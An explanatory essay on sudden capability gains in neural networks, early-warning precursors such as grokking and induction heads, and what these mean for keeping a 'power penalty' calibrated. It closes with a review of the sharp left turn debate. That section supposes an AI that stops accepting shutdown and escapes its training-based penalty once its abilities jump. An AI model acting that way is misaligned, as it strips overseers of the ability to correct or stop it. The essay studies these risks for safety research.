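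### What this means for a developer that trains once

A company that builds a frontier model usually can't afford to repeat the whole training run with other seeds. In a hypothetical case, it would see a score of 80% on some task if its run succeeded and zero if it didn't.

| Model size | Chance that a run succeeds | Average over many runs | Score of the one model trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 8% | 0% |
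| Medium | 30% | 24% | 0% |
| Large | 60% | 48% | 80% |
| Very large | 90% | 72% | 80% |

About a third of developers who trained one model at each size would get exactly the scores in the last column. They would see the ability appear suddenly in the large model, although the chance of success had been rising all along. Others would see it appear at a different size, or appear in one model and disappear in the next.

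Suppose a developer knew the average for each model size and used it as measured power. A small model that succeeded would have ten times its measured power, while a large one that succeeded would have less than twice. The average therefore understates a successful model's power most when success is rare, which is also when a developer is least likely to expect success.

The developer can avoid this error by testing the trained model itself on tasks unlike those in training. Variation between seeds makes measured power wrong only if the estimate comes from another model, such as a predecessor, a small trial version or an earlier run with the same settings. A developer that retrains a model to fix a fault should therefore measure its power again, even if it has changed nothing else.

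A developer could also learn that an ability is within reach by repeating small training runs. In the example, training ten small models would give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, and training 29 would give a 95% chance. Zhao and colleagues recommend forecasting both the chance that a run succeeds and how well a successful run performs.

Larger models don't always score higher, though. When Zhao and colleagues widened the counting models, the average score fell over part of the range before recovering, because a smaller share of the runs succeeded. The successful runs kept improving. An engineer who saw a larger model do worse might wrongly conclude that the ability was fading.

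Seeds matter much less for many other abilities. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 training runs of Pythia, another family of open language models, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes. Training was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, seeds mattered most at model sizes where success was possible but not yet reliable. A frontier model has probably learned most of the skills well within its capacity, whatever its seed. The seed is more likely to determine whether it has learned the skills at the edge of its capacity, including the new ones its developers have not yet measured.

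### Jumps within a training run

The most direct threat to a power penalty is an agent that changes abruptly while it is still learning. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for such changes in Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, again with ten seeds per size. Pythia's developers had saved a copy of each model, called a checkpoint, every 1,000 steps for most of the 143,000-step training run.

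One task was to continue a repeated sequence by giving 9 after the numbers 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8. The probability a model gave to the right answer stayed very low for a long time, then shot up between one checkpoint and the next. The timing varied from seed to seed, though larger models learned the task earlier on average. All models with 160 million or 410 million parameters eventually learned it, but some smaller models never did.

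The researchers traced the change to the models' attention heads. They copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first successful checkpoint into the one before it. This recovered most of the missing performance, which suggests that those patterns were most of what the earlier checkpoint lacked.

Probability is a continuous measure, but it can still make steady learning look sudden. If the loss on an answer falls in equal steps from 8 to 6, 4, 2 and 0, the model's probability for that answer rises from 0.0003 to 0.002, 0.02, 0.14 and 1. Baherwani and colleagues' second experiment is less open to this objection because it tracked the loss itself. They trained a one-layer model to predict 16 binary digits, each of which depended on three of the 16 digits before them. The loss on a digit stayed level, then dropped sharply when attention heads converged on the right three. When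 the researchers biased the heads towards the correct digits from the start, the model learned smoothly and almost immediately.

A jump like this would leave measured power out of date under any ordinary testing schedule. In a 90-day training run of 143,000 steps, 1,000 steps would take about 15 hours. Engineers who tested weekly would find out about three and a half days late on average. For this reason, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, that tests on intermediate checkpoints offer limited assurance about the finished model.

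But these are small models and simple tasks. Baherwani and colleagues also mostly used one prompt per task, because the moment of learning varied slightly between prompts, though they report that their findings hold for larger sets of prompts. A valuable real-world ability, such as getting into a locked server room, probably depends on many such skills. If the agent learns these skills at different times, the overall ability may grow more gradually than any one of them. But if the agent lacks only one skill, learning it may bring the whole ability at once.

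*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) describes a jump in an even smaller model, with 3.6 million parameters, trained with five seeds to write Shakespeare one character at a time. Between about epochs 230 and 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training text), the average length of the correct words it wrote rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The variety of its misspelled words peaked and then collapsed. Neither change was visible in the loss curve.

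Hong and Hong's set-up could have produced a metric artifact, although they argue that so many measures changing together rules one out. By default, the model always wrote its most probable next character, and they scored each word as correct or incorrect. Both choices can make smooth learning look abrupt, as multiple-choice grading and exact match do. The study is therefore weak evidence that the model's underlying skill jumped, but better evidence that a model's behavior can change quickly while its loss hardly changes. The second finding matters more to an engineer who has to measure power.

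### Breakthroughs that the average hides

A loss curve can be smooth even when many of the changes beneath it are sudden. Suppose the warehouse robot learns a hundred skills, one a week, each of them overnight. Its average score rises by one percentage point a week, so its graph is nearly a straight line. The average might go from 41% to 42% in the week the robot learns what key cards do. A penalty based on this average would track the robot's general ability almost perfectly but completely miss its new ability to open doors.

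*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA, a method for finding changes of this kind. For each training step, POLCA divides the change in loss on each example among a limited number of directions in which the model's weights can move. It then groups examples whose loss falls at the same time along the same direction, since these probably depend on the same skill.

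The researchers tried this on a 9-million-parameter model learning to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped examples by their ordinary loss curves, they could recover which digit of the answer the model was predicting, but not whether the sum required carrying a 1. In the best of these groups, about half the examples involved carrying, compared with 97% in the best group POLCA found.

The model's average loss levelled off after about 1,000 training steps. Of POLCA's groups, 35.5% had their sharpest change after that point, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, POLCA also found late changes linked to particular grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

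The method would be hard to apply to a frontier model. It needs very frequent checkpoints (every 20 steps in the addition experiment) and calculations that take a lot of compute to choose the directions. Kangaslahti and colleagues tested it only on small models with three layers.

More importantly for a power penalty, many of these breakthroughs are sudden only along one direction. The ordinary loss on the same examples was smoother because movements in other directions also affected it. A model's abilities depend on all its weights together, so a sharp change along one direction doesn't necessarily make the model suddenly more capable. In the addition experiment, engineers could probably have kept their estimate of the model's carrying skill up to date by using a separate test with only sums that require carrying.

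## How much warning comes before an ability appears

A sudden jump in power is less dangerous if engineers have warning of it. Some abilities depend on a structure that forms earlier inside the network, called a *precursor*. Engineers who know about the precursor can watch for it and start work on a new penalty before the ability appears. The time between the warning and the ability's appearance is the *lead time*.

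Much of what researchers know about precursors comes from two cases, grokking and induction heads.

### Grokking

*Grokking* happens when a network fits its training data early but learns to answer new questions only much later, and quite suddenly. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied it in a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The network had to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of those right, but it did badly on the other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

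The researchers took the finished network apart to see how it adds. It treats each number as an angle on a circle, adds the two angles and reads off the answer. It does this on five circles at once, and the numbers wrap around each circle at a different rate, or frequency. Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could check how much of this method was already present earlier in training. They used two measures:

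- *Restricted loss* is the network's error when it can use only the five frequencies. It falls as the circle method improves.
- *Excluded loss* is the error on the training pairs when the researchers remove the five frequencies. Memorised answers mostly survive the removal, so this loss rises as the network comes to rely on the circle method instead.

| Epochs | Inside the network | Answers to new pairs |
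|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training pairs | Poor |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The circle method forms gradually | Still poor |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers fade away | Suddenly almost all correct |

The network was therefore building the right method for about 8,000 epochs while its answers to new pairs barely improved. The memorised answers were still interfering with the correct ones during that time. They faded because of weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the network's weights and so favours the circle method, which needs smaller weights. The network never grokked without weight decay or something similar. With enough training data, it could answer new pairs as soon as it fitted the training pairs.

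Restricted and excluded loss are *progress measures*, numbers calculated from a model's internals that change continuously as a mechanism forms. An engineer who had tracked excluded loss from the start could have had thousands of epochs of warning, but would have needed to know the five frequencies, which the researchers found only by analysing the trained network. Nanda and colleagues also say they have no general way to predict from these measures when the jump will come.

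Other researchers have looked for measures that don't require reverse-engineering the network. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) proposes some that work without analysis of the task, though they reveal less about what the network is learning. The total size of the weights is even easier to track, but *ILDR* (2026) points out that it usually changes during or after the jump.

### Induction heads

An *induction head* is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If a text mentions "Gate Nine" and the word "Gate" appears again, the head makes "Nine" a more likely next word. It works for any pair of words, even words the model has never seen together.

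*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains that completing a repeated phrase such as "Gate Nine" takes two attention heads in different layers. The first, a previous-token head, marks each word with the word before it, so "Nine" is marked with "Gate". When "Gate" appears again, the second, an induction head, finds the word marked with "Gate" and copies it. The induction head can't work without the previous-token head, so the previous-token head is a natural precursor to watch.

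In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, which is perhaps the first 1 or 2% of a large model's training. The models also became much better at using earlier text to predict later tokens. Olsson and colleagues measured this by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. Before the change, the loss on the 500th token was lower by less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). Afterwards the difference was about 0.4 nats and stayed there for the rest of training.

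"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tested whether induction heads caused the sudden improvement in models' ability to learn from context by changing the architecture so that every attention head could see the previous token directly. One-layer models, which normally never show this improvement, now did, and deeper models improved earlier. This is good evidence for small models, but the paper describes the evidence as weaker for large ones, where other mechanisms may also contribute.

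An engineer who saw induction heads forming would know that the model's power was about to depend much more on what people put in its prompt.

The precursor seems to appear before the ability. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) checked saved copies of five Pythia models. At about 1 billion training tokens, the previous-token heads, which are the precursor, were already well developed, but there was almost no sign of induction. By the next saved copy, at about 2 billion tokens, both the induction heads and the ability to copy repeated text had appeared. In OLMo-2, a model from another open family, the precursor was present at 1 billion tokens without the ability, which had appeared by the next copy Howe checked, at 21 billion. These copies show the order of events, but they are too far apart to give a good estimate of how much warning an engineer would get.

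### A separate forecast for each training run

To measure lead time, Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language. The models differed only in their random seeds. The alarm went off when a model's previous-token score reached 0.10. Howe counted the ability as having arrived when repetition lowered the model's loss by at least 2 nats in two consecutive checks.

The ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, depending on the seed. The alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier, or about 15% of the training up to that point, and the lead ranged only from 825 to 1,125 steps. Models with earlier alarms gained the ability earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would mean the two orders were identical).

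An alarm based on training loss ranked the models equally well, but its median lead was only 50 steps, even though Howe chose its threshold with hindsight to give it the best chance. It was detecting the jump as it happened, so a good correlation alone is weak evidence that a warning is useful.

Howe then fixed the rule before testing it on new models. The rule predicted that the ability would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. This held for all ten wider models, which were trained on text with less repetition, and for nine of ten models trained on a different artificial language.

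Changing the speed of training broke this rule. Halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, made the gap between alarm and ability more than twice as long. So did halving the number of examples per update. What stayed roughly constant was the proportion. Across 80 runs, the alarm typically came at about 84% of the time to emergence, so

time of ability ≈ 1.19 × time of alarm

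Howe tested this version on five new models trained with a different learning rate, predicting that the ability would appear between 1.11 and 1.36 times the time of the alarm. It did in all five. This test was easier than the earlier ones because the predicted range is much wider. For an alarm at step 5,500, it covers 1,375 steps, compared with 300 under the fixed rule. Nobody knows why the figure is 84%, or whether it would be similar for other abilities.

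The study is a single-author preprint on small models and one simple ability. Howe recorded the predictions in a public code repository before the test runs. This makes it harder to adjust a rule after seeing the results, but no outside group supervised the process.

### False alarms

Howe tested whether the previous-token alarm would go off falsely by training 15 models that couldn't learn induction, either because their training text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. The alarm didn't go off in any of them.

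Howe then designed a language in which knowing the previous token helps predict the next one whether or not the text repeats, so models develop previous-token heads for a reason other than induction. All ten models that couldn't learn induction set off the alarm.

A stricter rule, which required both the previous-token signal and an early improvement in copying at the same check, gave no false alarms in the ten blocked models. In the models that did learn induction, its median lead was 1,900 steps. But Howe could design this rule only because researchers already understand how induction heads work. For the warehouse robot, a network structure that recognises cards might be a precursor to opening doors, or it might just help the robot avoid running over cards on the floor.

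*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (Wang, Ying and Kanamori, 2026) shows the tradeoff between false alarms and missed jumps for a more general alarm. The method tracks the probabilities a model gives to the right answers on 100 training examples. It fits a simple model to how those probabilities change over a short stretch of training, and the alarm goes off when the fit becomes unusually bad. The researchers tested it on five runs that grokked and 12 that didn't.

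| Alarm threshold | Grokking runs caught | False alarms | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times the normal error | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| 10 times, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| 20 times | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not given |

The median lead of 1,068 steps is very uncertain because there were so few runs, and its 95% interval is 142 to 2,426 steps. On another set of seeds, the middle rule caught no grokking runs. Wang and colleagues present the alarm as a way to find stretches of training that deserve a closer look, and don't claim it is a universal early warning.

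The false alarms would be an even bigger problem if jumps were rarer than in this test. If only 5 runs in 100 were heading for a jump, the middle rule would catch four of them and give 47 or 48 false alarms among the other 95, so about one alarm in 13 would be real.

Some warning signs appear much earlier. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) measures how much a network's training depends on the order in which it sees two batches of examples. In small models learning to translate commands into actions or to track nested brackets, this measure rose sharply before grokking in every run where Xu could time both events. In slow training runs, the rise came with at least 90% of the time to grokking still remaining.

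A very early warning may be a poor guide to when an ability will appear. For the translation task, Xu fitted a formula in which lead time grows faster than the time to grokking. When grokking takes more than about 39,000 steps, the formula gives a lead time longer than the whole run, which is impossible. The slowest run took about 115,000 steps. The lead times also come only from runs that grokked, so they don't show how often false alarms would occur.

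Xu found that suppressing part of the process behind the signal delayed grokking or prevented it. If this also worked for a dangerous ability, developers could hold the ability back while they worked on the penalty.

Howe's study of 466 grokking runs gives another reason to be careful with long lead times. One forecaster gave a median warning of 10,400 steps and avoided the most important kind of false alarm, in which the network had learned the wrong structure. But its lead collapsed on runs with an altered training method. Another alarm seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, until a follow-up test showed it was mostly detecting Howe's own changes to the training. A company that changes its training method for each new model could easily have the same problems.

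### Predicting what the next model will do

The alarms above give warning during a single training run. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues tried to predict whether a larger model would have an ability that smaller models lacked. Such a prediction could give developers months of notice.

Their method uses fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of one task. A model that fails a task when given a few examples in its prompt may succeed after fine-tuning on several hundred. The more examples the researchers used, the weaker the models that could start to do the task. They fitted this relationship with

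E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples, E is the pre-training loss below which the ability appears, and k, α and C are constants. To predict when a model will manage without fine-tuning, they set D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

Snell and colleagues fitted the formula on saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter model that did little better than chance on four tasks, and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tasks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 nats of the true threshold. They then left out the later copies to see how early they could have made the prediction.

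| Task | How much more compute the ability needed |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times |

If a developer quadrupled its training compute every year, these leads would equal about six months to a year of warning. This would be plenty of time for the warehouse engineers, who need a month to update a penalty.

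However, an error of 0.1 nats can mean a large difference in model size. In a separate experiment, Snell and colleagues predicted when Llama 2 models would start to solve a set of hard programming problems. They estimated that this would take a loss 0.15 nats below that of the 70-billion-parameter model, or about 325 billion parameters (with a range from 250 to 500 billion), which is more than four times the size. Nobody has checked this forecast, because Meta never released a Llama 2 model that large.

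The method also applies only to abilities that come from more pre-training, so it would miss one that came from a better training technique or a new tool. Snell and colleagues caution that fine-tuning on one task may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

Fine-tuning could still help with a power penalty even without a forecast. A robot that keeps learning on the job might soon reach the level that engineers can bring out by fine-tuning it on a few hundred examples. Its fine-tuned score may then be a safer measure of its power than its current score.

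Barez and colleagues describe another kind of forecast, for rare behaviour in a model that already exists. Researchers try a small sample of prompts, record the highest probabilities of a harmful response, and use these to estimate how likely such a response is in up to 1,000 times as many prompts. The method has worked for power-seeking actions, among other behaviours. It could show that an agent will sometimes do things it never did in a short test, but it doesn't predict new abilities.

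### Why hindsight makes warnings look better

According to the survey by Barez and colleagues, nearly all the evidence that internal changes come before changes in behaviour is retrospective. Researchers usually study a finished ability, work out which structure it depends on, and then look for that structure in earlier copies of the model. By then they know what to look for and roughly when it must have appeared.

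A network contains a huge number of quantities that change during training, and some will always have changed shortly before a jump. A researcher looking back can pick out one that did, but an engineer watching a new model doesn't know whether a jump is coming or which quantity would signal it.

Howe's blind tests avoid this problem because Howe fixed the rules before training the models, but the tests cover an ability that researchers had been studying for years. Snell and colleagues partly avoid it in their main tests. They hid the larger models' results from the fitting procedure, but they chose four tasks on which they already knew an ability would appear.

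Grokking may also be a poor guide to large language models, which differ from Nanda and colleagues' network in how much data they train on and how often each example is repeated. Barez and colleagues say that no study has shown that the numbers from grokking experiments apply to these models. However, there is some evidence of precursors outside grokking. Barez and colleagues cite one study in which a model formed structures for recalling facts while its factual knowledge had stopped improving, just before that knowledge improved rapidly.

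The survey also describes how developers could act on such warnings. They would monitor a training run, step in when a measure crosses a preset limit, and then check that the ability hasn't come back. No published system does all of this at scale.

### Whether the warning leaves time for a correction

A warning gives engineers time to recalibrate only if they know which precursor to watch and if

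lead time > time between checks + time to make the correction

If the warehouse engineers check for precursors every week and need 30 days to update the penalty, a precursor must appear at least 37 days before the ability for them to be sure of updating the penalty in time.

Suppose, just for illustration, that Howe's 84% held for every ability in a 90-day training run.

| Ability appears | Alarm could sound | Lead |
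|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | Day 1.7 | 7.5 hours |
| Day 30 | Day 25 | 4.7 days |
| Day 60 | Day 51 | 9.4 days |
| Day 90 | Day 76 | 14 days |

None of these lead times is long enough for a 30-day correction, even with constant monitoring. The alarm would come a month ahead only if an ability took about 191 days to appear. Induction heads would form by about day 2, and engineers who checked a copy of the model every 15 hours could easily miss the precursor.

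Even a few hours' warning is enough if the engineers pause training in time after the alarm sounds, because the warning period is a number of training steps, and no steps run during a pause.

Every false alarm also stops the work. A company that watched for 100 abilities, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm per training run, would get about five false alarms per run. It would be tempted to raise the alarm thresholds, which would shorten the warnings and cause it to miss more jumps.

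Engineers also can't measure an ability that the agent doesn't have yet. In the earlier key-card example, the robot's stale estimate of its chance of getting upstairs with the card was 0.15, and the true value was 0.9 once it learned to use the card. If the engineers tested the robot again as soon as they got the warning, they would still measure about 0.15. To use the warning, they would have to put the expected value of 0.9 into the penalty before the robot could achieve it. They could do this only if they knew that the precursor led to opening doors and roughly how much those doors were worth to the robot.

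Some gains in power have no precursor in the network, for example when a worker leaves a master key where a robot can reach it.

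## The sharp left turn argument and its critics

The sudden changes researchers have found in small models each involve one narrow skill, such as adding numbers or continuing a repeated phrase. In a *sharp left turn*, by contrast, an AI would become highly capable in many fields at about the same time, but its *alignment*, meaning its tendency to do what its developers intend, would not keep up. The AI might then stop responding to its power penalty altogether, in which case correcting the estimate behind the penalty would achieve nothing.

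### Soares's argument

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares (2022) predicts that some team will eventually build an AI whose skills carry over far beyond its training. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of highly capable AI. He expects such a system to master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world more or less alone. It wouldn't need training in each feat, just as people reached the Moon even though evolution never selected for rocket engineers.

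His reason is that very different kinds of training produce the same thinking skills. An AI that learns chess, programming and chemistry gets better at prediction and planning in all three, because the same logic underlies them. Soares describes good thinking as an attractor, like the bottom of a bowl that a marble reaches from any point on the side. But a good planner can plan for any goal, and Soares sees no similar force pulling an AI's goals towards the ones its developers want.

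*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Steven Byrnes, 2025) quotes a similar argument by Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argues that training corrects an AI's wrong beliefs because they make its predictions fail, but doesn't correct a goal that agrees with the developers' goal throughout training and differs only elsewhere, because that goal causes no failures in training. Zhao and colleagues' grammar experiment shows the same ambiguity on a small scale. Two rules fitted every training question, and some models learned one rule while others learned the other.

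Soares also expects greater skill to undo safe behaviour that had seemed secure. He imagines a company called OpenMind that trains its AIs in video games. It tries to teach them to accept being shut down by training them to let certain characters remove them from play, and to keep their impact low by training them not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft. This works until an AI's abilities increase sharply. The AI keeps what it learned about avoiding wishful thinking, because accurate beliefs help with any goal, but it stops accepting shutdown, because staying switched on also helps with almost any goal and it can now plan well enough to act on that.

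A power penalty has the same purpose as OpenMind's low-impact training. It also addresses half of a test problem that Soares borrows from Yudkowsky, in which an AI has to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate and then do nothing else. Copying the cells takes enormous ability, and the penalty is meant to keep the AI from doing anything beyond the task.

*Sharp Left Turn*, a later review of Soares's post, suggests how training could cause the break. For a while, a network may be a loose collection of rules of thumb that together roughly serve the developers' goal. A single coherent planner would earn more reward, so each training step moves the network towards one. But the planner would store its goals differently from the rules of thumb, and nothing in the training step carries the old goals over. The review compares the switch to grokking, where a network moves from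 memorised answers to a general method. This explanation is only a sketch, and the reviewer admits to not having worked on the problem or understanding it well.

### The comparison with human evolution

Soares uses human evolution as evidence both that capabilities can leap and that alignment fails when they do. To support the first claim, he points out that people with machines fly faster, higher and with more cargo than any other animal, so a graph of any of these measures over the history of life bends sharply once humans appear. Humans did this without being able to redesign their own brains, so Soares doesn't think a sharp left turn requires an AI that rewrites itself.

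His argument about alignment starts from the fact that natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, which is success at spreading one's genes, including through relatives. Hunger and sexual desire served this well enough in apes, which couldn't reason about genes. Humans learned to reason about them, but they didn't start eating and having sex for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms to have sex without reproducing.

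People disagree about whether humans count as a failure of alignment. One commenter on Soares's post objected that humans have been far more successful than other apes by any measure of genetic fitness. Byrnes describes similar arguments by Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, who point out that humans haven't gone extinct and that most people still want children. Byrnes notes that people don't care about genetic fitness itself, or they would bid their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor, but he doesn't try to settle the question. His main point is that anyone who had designed the first humans would be surprised by how people live now.

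Another commenter doubted that evolution has a goal to be aligned with, since biologists usually measure fitness relative to other members of the same species. A single case is weak evidence when people can't agree on what happened in it. Soares says that he is summarising his position at this point rather than arguing for it.

### Three claims in the argument

The argument is easier to assess as three separate claims, each of which would affect a power penalty differently.

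| Claim | What would happen to the AI | What would happen to a power penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities generalize widely | It becomes able to do things in many fields it never trained for | The estimate of its power goes out of date |
| Alignment methods fail | Training that kept earlier versions in line no longer works | The penalty stops governing what the agent does, even if the estimate is right |
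| Humans can't intervene in time | Developers don't notice, or notice but can't find a fix | The correction comes after the harm |

Wide generalization can be gradual, but it could be sudden if many skills had improved steadily and all depended on one that was still missing. Suppose the warehouse robot has learned the floor plan, the guards' shifts and how to drive a forklift, but forgets its plans at the end of every day. If the engineers give it a file for notes, any scheme that takes a week immediately becomes possible.

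The robot's capabilities could generalize widely even if both of the other claims were false. If the robot is a planner that estimates its own power with the same search it uses for its job, the notes might raise its ability and its penalty together. Even if the estimate did go out of date, the robot might still respond to the penalty, and the engineers might pause it that evening and restart it only once they had an updated estimate. The argument as a whole can also be unlikely even if each step is probably right. If each claim has a 60% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is only about 22%.

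A power penalty can fail without all three, though, if its estimate is outdated and the correction comes late. The robot might follow the formula faithfully and still take the key card, because the penalty would be wrong if it used January's figures, which put the card's value at zero.

If alignment methods do fail, even hourly recalibration of the penalty won't help, because the penalty will no longer affect what the robot does. How likely this is depends on the robot's design. A planner that calculates the penalty each time it compares actions doesn't need to have learned an aversion to power, so Soares's argument about learned goals doesn't apply to it directly. The argument does apply to a trained policy such as a language model, which is penalized only during training.

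One hope is that an agent with good goals would protect them. If the robot cared about not gaining power, it would have a reason to avoid any change that might make it stop caring. But it would need to have learned the right goal, and to be able to think about its own goals before its other abilities took off. A robot that had learned only to leave key cards alone could protect that goal and still get into the server room some other way.

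### Pope's objection

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), machine-learning researcher Quintin Pope agrees that humans went through a sharp left turn but thinks the cause was peculiar to evolution. He explains that an animal learns all its life, but nearly everything it learned is lost when it dies. Its genes survive, but natural selection changes them only slightly in each generation. Humans overcame this limit when they began to pass on knowledge through culture.

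Pope gives rough numbers. A brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, during which evolution makes one. If culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what people learn, it still gains on evolution by a factor of

1.2 billion × 1/10,000 = 120,000

or roughly 100,000. On this account, human brains had been improving smoothly for a long time, and the leap came when culture removed a single bottleneck.

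AI training doesn't waste learning on a comparable scale, because developers put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep the result. Some researchers have tried *meta-learning*, in which an outer learning process shapes an inner one, as evolution shaped the brain. One well-known method used 10 to 40 times as much computing power in the inner process as in the outer one, and later researchers got about the same performance with almost no computing in the inner process. Pope argues that to reproduce evolution's leap, a developer would have to give an inner learner about a billion times the resources of the outer one, leave human values out of its objective, and let it run unsupervised.

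Pope also rejects the comparison between condoms and a failure of alignment. Soares treats our ancestors' environment as training and the modern world as deployment. But people alive today learned from scratch in the modern world, so Pope regards them as a new training run on different data. If the warehouse engineers trained two robots in different buildings, they wouldn't be surprised if the robots had different habits. That difference would tell them little about what one robot would do if they moved it to another building.

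Pope thinks AI progress could still speed up when AI systems contribute to AI research or gather their own new training data. He expects either to be less abrupt than the arrival of human culture and to leave developers time to experiment. Gathering data worries him more, because a model gets its values mainly from its data and hardly at all from details such as its architecture.

He expects alignment methods to survive these changes. He lists eight methods and eleven recent advances in capability, and predicts that none of the advances would badly damage any of the methods, though some methods would need adjusting. He suggests checking this by choosing a method and an advance at random and trying them together. To test a power penalty in the same way, researchers could train a robot under the penalty, give it a better network or a longer memory, and see whether it still leaves cards on benches.

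Most of the advances on Pope's list, such as better ways to divide work among chips and a better balance between model size and data, made training cheaper or more stable. None of the eleven suddenly made a model competent in a field where it had no ability before, so a method that kept working through all of them might still fail after a much larger change.

Pope makes an exception for methods that depend on a network's internal structure, because a new architecture may have a different structure. These methods would include the precursor alarms that Howe and others have tested. Even if Pope is right about everything else, a change of architecture could leave engineers without early warning.

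### Replies to Pope

Soares had partly answered Pope's objection in a follow-up post published before Pope wrote it. He expects many of an AI's gains to come from outside gradient descent, the process that adjusts a network's weights during training, just as most human know-how is in culture and textbooks and very little is in genes. Pope treats culture as the reason the human case won't repeat itself, but Soares sees it as an example of the danger, because training that rewards good behaviour can't easily shape what an agent learns elsewhere.

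The warehouse robot's notes would be an example of this. If the robot wrote down a way to open doors, a penalty that worked only through training would have no effect on the new skill. However, Pope's numbers suggest that even if an agent's notes outpaced its training, the gap would be far smaller than the one between culture and genes.

Liron Shapira offers a thought experiment in *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*, a recording of his 2023 debate with Pope. Someone surveying the Earth a million years ago would have seen fish that had learned to swim and beavers that had learned to build dams, but nothing to suggest that one species would go to the Moon. The example is a fair warning against assuming that an AI's future skills will resemble its training. But it includes no account of what would cause the change in an AI or how long it would take, and a penalty's designers need to know both.

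A commenter on Soares's post asked why abilities and dangerous goals should arrive together, even if the same logic underlies both. Matter and energy are also the same thing at a deep level, but humans learned to harness huge amounts of energy without being able to create matter in bulk. Likewise, an AI might become an excellent scientist long before it pursued any goal consistently enough to resist being switched off. Engineers would then have a highly capable agent to study, and time to correct its penalty.

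### Byrnes on autonomous learning

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but he thinks Pope's account of culture leaves out most of what made culture powerful. People pass on ideas, but they also judge which ones are right and build on those. Language models already take in ideas on a vast scale, but in January 2025 Byrnes thought that no public model could judge ideas and build on them in a lasting way. A person who realises that a belief makes no sense can drop it for good, whereas a model that spotted the same mistake would lose the correction at the end of the conversation unless its developers retrained it.

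Byrnes places the sharp left turn at the point where AI systems can do all of this for themselves, an ability he calls open-ended autonomous learning. His example is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody has given them new information.

AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, could also improve without new information, because the rules of chess determine who wins each game. Proof-checking software can similarly verify results in mathematics. Economics and business have no such automatic check, so people have to rely on their own sense of whether an idea is coherent. Byrnes expects AI to eventually have that sense in every field.

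Byrnes's description of the models of January 2025 may no longer be accurate, and he warned at the time that unreleased systems might already be changing. An introduction to lectures by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, published with Christiano (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describes mathematics as a field that AI has already automated. This doesn't settle whether Byrnes's transition has begun, because mathematics is the field where results can be checked most reliably.

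Byrnes and Pope disagree about what limits an AI that learns this way. Pope expects it to need new data for each new field, so its developers could follow its progress by watching what it collects. Byrnes points out that some scientists learn far more than others from the same number of measurements, and that published papers are full of data nobody has analysed properly. If he is right, the warehouse engineers couldn't judge the robot's power from how much data or computation it had used.

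Byrnes replaces the evolution analogy with a story about a designer called Ev, who built the human brain 100,000 years ago and wanted people to spread their genes. She gave them a taste for sugar, an aversion to pain and a liking for new places, tested them in Africa, and was satisfied. When she returns today, she finds ice cream, video games and contraceptive pills. People still have the drives she gave them, and no one has redesigned their brains, but they have invented thousands of options that she never considered when she chose those drives.

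The designers of a power penalty are in much the same position as Ev. They choose auxiliary goals and test the penalty in a world whose options they know. If the AI later invents new options, even a penalty that passed every test may be the wrong size for them. But unlike Ev, who has to go away for 100,000 years, the designers can stay and supervise the AI while it is running, and Byrnes agrees that this could make a big difference. He has less faith in tests before release, because an AI that goes on learning will meet ideas that no test included.

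Byrnes would bet that the transition will be more gradual than a single training run. He suggests that it might take a couple of years, though he expects people to waste that time. Engineers who tested the robot every three months could update its penalty eight times in two years, so on his account a late correction would result more from neglect than from a lack of time.

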